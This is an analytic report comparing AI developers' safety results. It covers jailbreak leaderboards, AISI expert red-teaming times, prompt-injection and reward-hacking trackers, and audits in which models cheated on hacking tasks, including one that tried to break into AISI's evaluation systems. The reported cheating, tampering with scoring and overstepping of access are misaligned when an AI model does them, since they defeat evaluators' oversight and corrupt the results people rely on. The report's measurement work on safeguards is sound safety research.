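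In the Failure First data, partial pooling would shrink a developer's raw gap to about a quarter of its size if the developer had one model, and to about half if it had three. Attacks on Nvidia's three models succeeded 13.9 percentage points more often than expected for their size, and partial pooling would cut this gap to about 7 points. The estimate of τ is also more useful than eta squared, because it describes how much developers differ in general and doesn't automatically grow with the number of developers in the sample.

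Researchers already use mixed-effects models to analyze results from ordinary tests of ability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits them to 29,923 results from 54 language models on nine tests, with few results for some combinations of model and test. *AI Cartography* (2026) includes the language model's contributor as one source of variation in test scores.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026) applied the method to safety in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They put 72 models in control of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. A judge model found breaches of medical ethics in 13.5% of the average Claude model's responses, compared with 28.0% for Gemini, 36.9% for GPT and 80.7% for Llama.

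In a mixed model fitted to 45 open-weight language models from four families, an increase of one standard deviation in size (on a logarithmic scale) lowered the breach rate by 10.5 percentage points, and a release date one standard deviation later lowered it by 13.0 points. The estimated variance between families was zero.

This is the strongest result against a developer effect, but Nakao and Takemoto call it only suggestive, because four families are very few for estimating a variance. If the families were equally large and their true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate would still be zero a little over a quarter of the time. The Llama models also belong to generations that Meta released in 2024, while other families continue into 2026, so the date term may have absorbed some of the effect specific to Llama. Other organisations had retrained some models in these families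 for medical use. The analysis excludes Claude, Gemini and GPT because their sizes aren't public, so the result doesn't cover the developers with the lowest breach rates.

The standard mixed model for partial pooling assumes that developer effects are unrelated to capability, whereas an ordinary regression with separate intercepts does not. If the developers with the most capable models also have the safest ones for other reasons, the mixed model's estimate of k shifts from the slope within developers towards the slope between them. Adding each developer's average capability as a predictor fixes this, because the model then estimates the two slopes separately.

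Counting a developer's models can also overstate how much is known about the developer. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that small models built on the same pretrained model fall to nearly the same jailbreaks. Several releases from one pretraining run therefore provide less evidence about a developer than the same number of separately pretrained models. A mixed-effects model can account for this by grouping each developer's language models by pretraining run.

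### Errors in the scores

Most safety scores depend on a judge model, and judges disagree. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured this disagreement on AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons. Three judges rated 141 responses from four leading models under several wordings of the judging instructions. Messing estimated that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average safety score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing more on some responses than on others, and 12.4% came from the wording of the instructions affecting judges differently.

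The usual error bars leave out the variation that comes from the choice of judge and wording. In Messing's safety test and a second application, they were 53% to 70% too narrow. Testing more responses doesn't help much, because a strict judge will score all of them strictly. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, but would cost nine times as much.

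Disagreement between judges affects comparisons between developers less than these figures suggest. A judge that marks every model down by 10 points leaves the gaps between them unchanged. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that most disagreement between reliable judges is a uniform shift of this kind, although it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement cancels out. In the paper's tests, the model under test had more influence on the score (a partial eta squared of 0.52) than the model that asked the questions (0.28) or the judge (0.25). Changing the questioner did alter the comparison between models in those tests.

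The more serious problem for measuring a developer effect is a judge that favours one developer's style, for example by scoring long, apologetic refusals higher than short ones. Messing's analysis doesn't separate out this kind of error. Gautam and colleagues tested only versions of one developer's model, Qwen3.5, in their main analysis, so this error can't be detected from their results either. Using judges from several developers would reduce the risk, as would human ratings of a sample of responses from each developer's models.

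Too few tests can also hide real differences. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) scored each model in ten areas, such as misinformation, self-harm and privacy. The averages ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R, a gap of 34 points. No pair of models differed significantly after a correction for the 190 possible comparisons, because with ten scores per model, a gap had to reach about 41 points.

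Much of this lack of power came from the analysis. Models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, and Contreras's comparison of models treated these differences between areas as random noise. But all the models were tested on the same ten areas, so comparing them area by area makes more sense. A rough recalculation on that basis, using the published figures, raises the overall F from 1.68 to about 6.4 and lowers the gap needed for significance to about 21 points, so the gap between the top and bottom models would easily be significant.

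Contreras's figures are also strong evidence of a developer effect. The 20 models come from ten developers, and differences between developers account for more than 90% of the variance in safety scores (eta squared). Chance alone would produce 47%, and the share adjusted for this is still at least 85%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano scored 85.5%, 83.1% and 85.3% for safety. Nano is much less capable than GPT-4.1, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* lists their GPQA scores as 50.3% and 66.3%. xAI's Grok 3 scored only 68.7% for safety.

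This calculation doesn't adjust for capability or release date, but capability can hardly explain why Nano scored so far above Grok 3. Part of the developer effect may still be a difference in style. One of the ten policies requires a disclaimer on medical, legal and financial advice, so a developer whose models routinely add them scores well on it. Contreras's company sells the testing tool and its automated scorer, whose ratings matched a human rater's on 93% of a sample of responses.

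Noise in a safety score makes the developer effect less certain, but noise in the capability score tends to flatten the slope and can make the developer effect look too large. Suppose that safety really rose by 1 point for each point of capability, so that capability accounted for 20 of the 30 points between A and B. If half of the variation in capability scores among each developer's models were noise, the estimated slope would be about 0.5. Capability would then appear to account for only 10 points, and the developer effect would appear to be 20 points, twice its true size. A capability score that measures the wrong skills can also exaggerate the developer effect. *Safety, or Just Capability?* acknowledges that its combination of MMLU and GPQA may miss a model's ability to act as an agent.

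### What regression cannot fix

More data would reduce most of these errors, but rich developers would still be able to buy both capability and safety. In the example, A's weakest model has a capability of 50 and B's strongest has 40. The 26-point difference "at equal capability" therefore assumes that B's line would continue at the same slope if B built better models, because A and B have no equally capable models to compare.

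Mertens and colleagues had a similar difficulty even with 809 models. Their estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to distinguish either company from the small developers that serve as the baseline, likely because these companies' models used far more computing power than most others in the sample, so there are few similar models to compare them with.

Controlling for capability can also hide part of the effect of a developer's investment. Training on human ratings can make a model better both at following instructions and at refusing dangerous ones. If a developer spends heavily on this training and its model's capability score rises too, the regression attributes some of the resulting safety to capability, so the developer effect understates how much the investment improved safety.

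A gap in safety scores can also overstate the developer's contribution, because developers who put the same amount of work into safety can end up with different scores. Chang and colleagues gave 150 small models the same safety training. Differences in the pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked, and the rest came from random differences between training runs, such as the order of the examples. The models had only a billion parameters, so the proportions may be different for leading models.

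Failure First describes Google and Anthropic as "over-invested" in safety and Nvidia as "under-invested", although it has no figures for what any of them spent. Using a single number per developer can also obscure large differences between that developer's models. In Failure First's data, attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time on one OpenAI model and 15.3% on another, a wider gap than the one between the averages for Nvidia (38.8%) and Anthropic (9.0%). If a developer puts more safety work into its flagship than into its cheaper models, the developer's intercept averages over those differences in investment.

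A direct test would compare developer effects with what each developer spent. The sample size would be the number of developers, however many models each had released. With twelve developers, the correlation between spending and safety would have to exceed 0.58 to be statistically significant, and part of it could still be due to the developers' wealth.

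## Tests of misuse safeguards under identical attacks

Failure First tested developers' models on partly different prompts, which weakened its comparison. Two organisations have avoided this problem by attacking several developers' models in the same way. AISI's experts pursue the same goal against each model and record how long they take to reach it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs one fixed set of attacks against every model and counts how many work.

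Experts adapt their attacks to each model, so the time they take to break its safeguards depends on their skill and luck. Using a fixed set of attacks removes the attacker's skill from the comparison, but it favours a developer that has already trained its models against those attacks.

### How long experts need

AISI's experts look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards. They attacked two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, with requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

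AISI doesn't name the two models or say whether they come from the same developer, so the result could reflect either one developer's improvement or a mix of progress over time and a gap between developers. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the AISI researcher Davies (2025), gives approximate times for other comparisons that isolate the developer or the category of request.

| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target | Ratio |
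|---|---|---|---|
| Models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, different categories of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) | 30 |

AISI gives a single time for each target, and single times are noisy. If an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, the times for two equally well-defended models would differ at least tenfold in 18% of comparisons and at least fortyfold in 5%. Experts probably make steadier progress than that, and AISI saw the same unevenness across its latest round of tests, so the gap between developers is unlikely to be luck, though the exact ratios are unreliable.

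Expert times can also show a gap between developers only if they were measured at about the same date. Davies calls expert time a rough metric and says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A model that took 7 hours to break in 2025 might take less now, even with the same safeguards.

Access to a model's weights also matters. AISI's experts broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well-defended closed models. Similarly, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that his team has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. He thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

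Open weights are only part of the reason such models break easily. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI attacked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One public jailbreak, written for the previous DeepSeek model, worked on the new one unchanged. Anyone using the model over the internet could have used this jailbreak without needing the weights. DeepSeek could have trained the new model against it before release.

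### Whether effort explains the differences

AISI bases its conclusion that safeguards depend mostly on effort and resources partly on these differences in expert time. Davies says he has seen little evidence that smarter models see through attacks by themselves, as people once expected. The weak trend in the competition data (R² = 0.097) is small beside a fortyfold gain in six months. Davies credits that gain to companies' targeted investment, for example in monitoring models and extra training against attacks.

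AISI tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with OpenAI, and Constitutional Classifiers with Anthropic. It reported attacks to both companies and worked with them to fix the vulnerabilities, so it could watch the companies add defences and check whether its own attacks became harder.

But AISI doesn't give figures for staff or spending, and without them the reasoning can become circular: a model's resistance to attack is taken as evidence that its developer tried hard. AISI's help is also part of the effort, since companies that work closely with it may have stronger safeguards partly because AISI attacked them.

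The variation within a single model supports AISI's conclusion better than the gap between developers does. If experts need 5 hours to get past a model's safeguards for biological requests but 10 minutes for other harmful requests, then general capability, release date and the developer's wealth can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases. Davies attributes it to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of biological requests.

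Biological misuse may also be easier to defend against. AISI notes that when a category has few harmless uses, developers can apply strict safeguards with little effect on ordinary users. According to Gleave, biology has a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous questions. In chemistry, international treaties already list the weapons agents, and the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, which overlaps with ordinary industry. Malicious software can closely resemble legitimate system software, and AI developers earn much of their revenue from coding. The same effort might therefore prevent biological misuse more effectively than misuse in these other areas.

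The nature of the subject doesn't explain the gap between developers, since both models in that comparison faced biological requests. Investment could explain both gaps. But the gaps could also have different causes, with capability or a better technical idea explaining the one between developers and the nature of the subject explaining the other.

Gleave also says that when FAR.AI reports what it considers a serious universal jailbreak, one developer may treat it as an emergency while another replies that fixing this kind of problem isn't on its roadmap. This is an anecdote, and he doesn't name the companies, but it suggests that some of the variation comes from developers' priorities as well as from how much they can afford.

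### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026 with four models. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes how the test works.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests have a plainly harmful purpose. The other half are technical questions with no stated purpose but few legitimate uses. The researchers prepared 1,500 attacks from a collection of mostly public techniques. A program made 1,000 of the attacks by combining techniques at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500.

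A judge model checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details that the researchers had listed for that request. An attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three checks, so a helpful-sounding answer that left out the harmful details didn't count.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested each attack in three stages. They first tried it on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

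| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

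The counts alone show a clear gap between the models. Among the random attacks, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini. When 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%. Among the expert's attacks, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with probably less than 0.6% for the two models that withstood them.

The $58 and $278 figures are the average amounts FAR.AI spent on using the model per universal jailbreak found. At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks imply a total of about $3,700. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound on what an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This bound depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on how strong the safeguards are, so readers can't use it to tell which of the two best models is stronger.

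*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, describes the spread in costs as more than a hundredfold. The bound is more than 100 times Grok's average cost, but only about 50 times Gemini's. The comparison also mixes an average with a bound. Timm and colleagues separately calculate the cost for an attacker who needs only one reliable jailbreak, allowing for near-copies of the same attack. The median across domains is then $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, so the bound is 87 times Grok's median and 36 times Gemini's.

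The two methods rank the models in the same order but the domains in different orders. In the simple averages, Grok was cheapest to jailbreak for cyberattacks, at $24. The second method puts that cost at $206, the highest of any domain in which FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Grok.

FAR.AI's test conditions differed slightly between models, but the main difference favored the models with weaker safeguards. Grok and Gemini ran at their highest reasoning settings throughout, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, while Fable 5 and Sol ran at a medium setting in the first stage. The judge was an OpenAI model, which could have biased the comparison. However, human reviewers checked 100 answers from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and found no successful jailbreaks that the judge had missed.

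The gap also existed in the previous generation of models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of Fable 5 and Sol, but found many for Grok 4.3. Older models from Anthropic and OpenAI therefore resisted attacks that worked on the newer Grok 4.5, which is hard to explain by industry-wide progress.

### Biology as a special case

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. Grok and Gemini were vulnerable in every other domain, but the biology result is evidence that their developers could build stronger safeguards than they had in those domains. Gleave explains that the whole industry started with biology, that companies' voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for use.

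Part of this result may come from the scoring. In a human-labelled sample, the judge missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks, more than in any other domain. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge missed 27% in explosives, which would limit scores there to 73%, but FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks in that domain, so the judge must miss fewer successes when an attack is very effective. Even so, the threshold was probably harder to reach for biology.

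Comparing two versions of Grok avoids most of this problem, since the same judge scored both. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, FAR.AI found about as many on the newer model as on the older one, or more. A general gain in capability should have helped in every domain, and biology had not become easier to defend, so SpaceXAI probably did some targeted work on biology between the two versions, although FAR.AI has no record of what SpaceXAI changed.

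This is some of the best evidence that the strength of safeguards depends on developers' effort. It also shows convergence in one area that an overall score would not show. On requests about biology, Grok caught up with the leaders as far as this test can measure, but it stayed far behind on the other requests.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. It defines a set of popular attack techniques and ways of combining them. To meet the standard, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily found attack of these kinds from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

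FAR.AI set the standard at a level developers can reach with publicly described defences that several already use in their products. These include filters on requests and answers, monitors that read a model's reasoning before it replies, and monitors of the model's internal activity. A model that fails the standard is open to attacks that competitors' products already stop, but meeting it does not rule out serious weaknesses.

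Two of the four models failed the standard, which is evidence against the shared-research explanation. Public knowledge alone had not brought every developer up to a common baseline by July 2026.

The developers of Grok and Gemini may still be catching up. Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues attribute the best current safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A developer that started a year later might reach the same level in 2027. Running the same attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from mid-2025 would show whether Grok and Gemini are about a year behind or further.

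FAR.AI, like AISI, attributes strong safeguards to investment without measuring it. The dates when Anthropic and OpenAI deployed their defences don't show what they spent, or whether Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI spent less. Even with spending figures, four developers would be too few to show that spending made the difference, because the two biggest spenders would have the two strongest safeguards one time in six by chance.

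The test also doesn't measure how much strong safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, a safeguard treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests.

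### Stronger attackers and newer models

FAR.AI tested only fairly cheap attacks. It left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can work better against strong safeguards but cost much more to run, and it deliberately held back some other methods. AISI's experts are not limited in these ways, and by the time of AISI's trends report they had broken every system they had tested. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol are consistent with AISI's results.

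If skilled attackers could break all four models in about the same time, the better safeguards would stop only unskilled attackers. Gleave's estimate that the strongest models take weeks to break and AISI's times for different developers both suggest that the gap between developers remains under skilled attack. But neither organisation has published results of adaptive attacks on these four models under equal conditions.

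FAR.AI sends its attacks through each developer's online service, so its results reflect the combined effect of the model's training and the filters. They can't show whether two developers' models differ or only their filters do.

Developers can give testers the access needed to measure a model's own resistance to misuse separately from the effect of its filters. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI tested both models' hacking skills with their cyber safeguards disabled. Attacking the same model with its filters on and off would show how much each layer contributes.

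But AISI depends on companies for such access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute might not get to test either company's new models, although it has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI also shared most of its earlier results only with governments and companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Because the public report doesn't name the models, outsiders can't compare the times it reports with what each developer invested.

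Results go out of date quickly. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. FAR.AI gave the companies its full findings before publication, so they may have fixed some of the weaknesses before the leaderboard appeared. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard after each major release, but the July results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

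Gray Swan has tested those two models with its own jailbreaks. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Neon and 1.4% on Astra. Google DeepMind's model was again the weaker one, but these results don't show whether the gap has narrowed since July, because the attacks and the measure are different. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. Even a team that attacked the same developers' models every year would have to add new attacks as the old ones stopped working.

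## Public trackers of refusals and agent conduct

FAR.AI attacked only four models, and tested only whether they would help with weapons or cyberattacks. In the first three days of December 2026, Gray Swan, Artificial Analysis and Arena (a company that ranks models by users' votes) opened public trackers that cover many more models. Two of these trackers also test how models behave as agents. So far the trackers mainly show how much developers differ, because they are too new to show whether the gaps are shrinking.

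### How the gaps change with the property

Gray Swan's tracker has 17 tests and reports on 78 models. Twenty models have taken its reward-hacking test. According to Faisal, each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. A model's score is its average cheating rate across the 25 scenarios.

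The seven models that cheated least are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Rates for Google's Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% for Neon to 19.5%, and rates for the four open-weight models range from 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

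The differences among the best models are less certain than they look. Each scenario is worth 4 points, so a model would score 0.8% if it cheated in just one of five runs of a single scenario, and 8.0% if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never elsewhere. The confidence interval around Opus 5.5's score runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers almost the whole range between Astra's score and Neon's. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are clearly worse. Even if each of them always cheated in some scenarios and never in the others, chance in which scenarios Gray Swan chose would usually move their scores by no more than about 20 points.

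The tracker's tests of chemical and biological misuse, which measure how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, cover 54 models. Astra, Neon and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol have results on all three tests:

| Property | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon | Neon's rate ÷ Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 10 |
| Help with chemical weapons, per attempt | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 4.1 |
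| Help with biological weapons, per attempt | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 2.1 |

The gap between Astra and Neon is smallest for biological misuse, both in percentage points and as a ratio. That fits FAR.AI's results, where biology was the only domain in which all four developers' safeguards held. But the gap widens for an attacker who keeps trying. If 15 attempts were independent, an attacker would get help with chemical weapons at least once 59% of the time from Neon and 19% of the time from Astra. The real figures are lower because some requests fail however often an attacker repeats them.

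Cheating rates vary unusually widely across the industry when measured in percentage points, but less clearly so when measured as ratios. In November, Gray Swan ran a public competition in which about 4,500 people tried to break the safeguards of leading models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That is a gap of 11 percentage points, compared with 62 for cheating. The highest rate was 38 times the lowest in the competition and 79 times the lowest for cheating. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ, but most of the contrast in points comes from how often the worst models cheat.

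The order of developers also changes for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives the chance that at least one of 15 such attacks works. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest chances, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. The chance was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% for Nemotron.

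In the same generation of models, Google leads on resisting prompt injection but trails OpenAI and Anthropic on avoiding cheating. Neither general capability nor a single overall level of safety investment easily explains both results. They make more sense if Google put more work into preventing prompt injection than into preventing cheating, although the tracker doesn't show what work it did.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to please them. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and it keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. It is building 12 more tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last in both the November competition and the prompt-injection test, so there is no sign that Gray Swan favoured it.

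### The spread within one developer

Reward hacking rates among Google's models range from 8.0% for Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That 55-point gap is larger than the 50-point gap between Astra and Grok 4.7, and far larger than the 7-point gap between the best models from OpenAI and Google. Knowing only that Google made a model is therefore little help in predicting how often it cheats.

Size is one possible reason, since Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models. Smaller models may be worse at working out what a user would object to, or may take shortcuts because they can't do the task properly. But Sol is also a cheaper model, and it cheats hardly more than Astra. A developer can evidently keep cheating low in a cheaper model, so size alone doesn't push the rate to 60%.

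Release date may explain part of the gap, because Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation and Google may have changed its training since. But release date can't explain the differences within Gemini 4, because Google released Hydrogen and Neon only six days apart, on 12 and 18 November. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate. That difference is the same as if Hydrogen had cheated in every run of two to three more scenarios, so chance could account for some of it.

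The remaining explanation is Google's choices about training and safeguards. Filters against weapons requests don't stop an agent from deleting a colleague's file, so the cheating rate probably depends mostly on how Google trained each model. Google may have given its flagship more safety training than its cheaper models, or some of Flash's training tasks may have accidentally rewarded shortcuts. Only Google's training records for the two models could show the cause.

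OpenAI's models are much more alike. The four best scores on the reward-hacking test, from 0.8% to 4.1%, all belong to OpenAI models, so for OpenAI the developer does predict a model's conduct on this test. One plausible reason is that OpenAI trains its cheaper models the same way as its flagship.

Results were also somewhat consistent across tests among the weakest performers. Google and SpaceXAI made the two models with the highest cheating rates, and they also made the two models that FAR.AI jailbroke for less than $300 each in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The two tests covered different models and measured different properties, so this is modest evidence that some developers have weaker safety in general, although Google's lead on prompt injection counts against it.

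### Filters and open weights

Artificial Analysis' Safety Index combines five evaluations and covers 56 models. Four of the evaluations are public, and the fifth tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. A model's score is a weighted average of how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests on the same subjects, with more weight on refusals. Two models can therefore have the same score even if one refuses more harmful requests and the other answers more harmless ones.

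The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as mass-casualty weapons, and leaves out subjects like bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. This makes it a reasonable test for a common baseline, because if one developer's model does worse than another's, the cause is unlikely to be a disagreement about what a model should do.

Artificial Analysis plots both the index and the refusal rate against general capability. These charts have the same weakness as any correlation across models. A second weakness is that Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' online services, including any filters there, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without separate filters.

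Suppose two developers each train a model to refuse 80% of harmful requests. The first offers its model only through an online service, where a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers the model still gives, so the service stops 98% of harmful requests. The second publishes its model's weights, and testers run the model without a filter, so it stops only 80%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from how testers access the models, since both are equally well trained. Even if the second developer had trained its model to refuse 90%, the model would still appear 8 points worse.

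This setup is right for measuring what an attacker faces, but it confounds the effect of the developer with that of the form of access. Regression can't easily separate the two, because many developers offer their leading models in only one form. The setup can also exaggerate how much capability improves safety, because the most capable models are closed, and their filters would make safety appear to rise with capability even if capability had no effect on refusals.

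There are two ways to remove the difference in access. With the developer's cooperation, a tester could switch off a closed model's filters, as AISI has done for its tests of hacking skills. The easier way is to compare open-weight models only with one another. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate chart for them, and Arena's first agent safety board covers only open-weight models.

Arena used 180,000 real conversations between people and AI systems to collect 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026, in Chinese) reports that Arena gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which worked as agents in a simulated environment with no internet connection. Other models then judged whether the agent had actually helped with the request.

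On average, the agents carried out about 15% of the dangerous requests. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%. Kimi K3.1 Pro came next with 8.4%, and M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest at 44.2%. With 3,675 runs per model, this twelvefold gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Filters can't explain it either, because Arena ran all the models in the same way. The differences must therefore come mainly from the models. This is some of the better evidence in the trackers that developers' training choices matter, but the results don't separate the effects of those choices from those of capability, and they don't include what the developers spent.

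The models carried out more of the requests when asked repeatedly, though the increase was smaller than one might expect. M3.1 Flash carried out 68.3% of the requests at least once in five tries. If the tries had been independent, the figure would have been 95%. The model refused nearly a third of the requests every time and carried out others fairly reliably. A developer might therefore improve its score substantially by finding the kinds of request its model tends to accept.

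Fraud may be one of them. The models carried out 18.9% of fraud requests but only 11.6% of cyberattack requests. They complied in 26.9% of runs that started with a tool call, such as running a command, but in only 2.1% of runs that started with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing, which a test that scored only the final answer would miss.

A low score on the board doesn't show that a model resists attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the second-lowest rate on Arena's test but one of the highest for prompt injection on Gray Swan's. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards. Developers of open-weight models may be converging on refusing plain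 requests while their models remain far behind the best closed models at resisting attack. Arena plans to test closed models the same way, which will help to check this if Arena accounts for those models' filters.

### Tests that every developer failed

Some tests of agents have found the same failing in models from every developer tested. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had tried to cheat. One task was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

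The rates were broadly similar. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, lists them for 475 runs of each model:

| Developer | Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

OpenAI's models averaged 12.7% and Anthropic's 8.5%, and the two ranges don't overlap. This looks like a small developer effect, though chance could explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The order is the reverse of Gray Swan's in December, when OpenAI's models cheated least. Anthropic may have made more progress since then, or the two companies' models may respond differently to hacking puzzles and ordinary jobs. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the model that reviewed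 the runs may have missed some attempts.

A larger audit by the security company Dreadnode found that cheating was much more common. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models from seven developers 23 hacking puzzles from Cybench, a public test. The models could search the web, where people have published solutions to these puzzles. Every model attempted the puzzles three times, once with no instructions about cheating, once with instructions to solve them legitimately, and once with a warning that listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure. A judge model and a search program reviewed each run, and a human settled their disagreements.

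With no instruction, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of the puzzles, and 37.1% of their successes involved cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two of them without cheating. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that never tried to cheat, but it also passed no puzzles, so the lack of attempts may reflect low capability rather than restraint.

| Developer | Models | Average cheating rate, no instruction | Lowest and highest model | Average with severe warning |
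|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 44.2% | 17.4%, 65.2% | 6.5% |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 37.0% | 21.7%, 52.2% | 23.9% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 33.3% | 21.7%, 56.5% | 8.7% |
| Alibaba | 4 | 32.6% | 17.4%, 43.5% | 12.0% |
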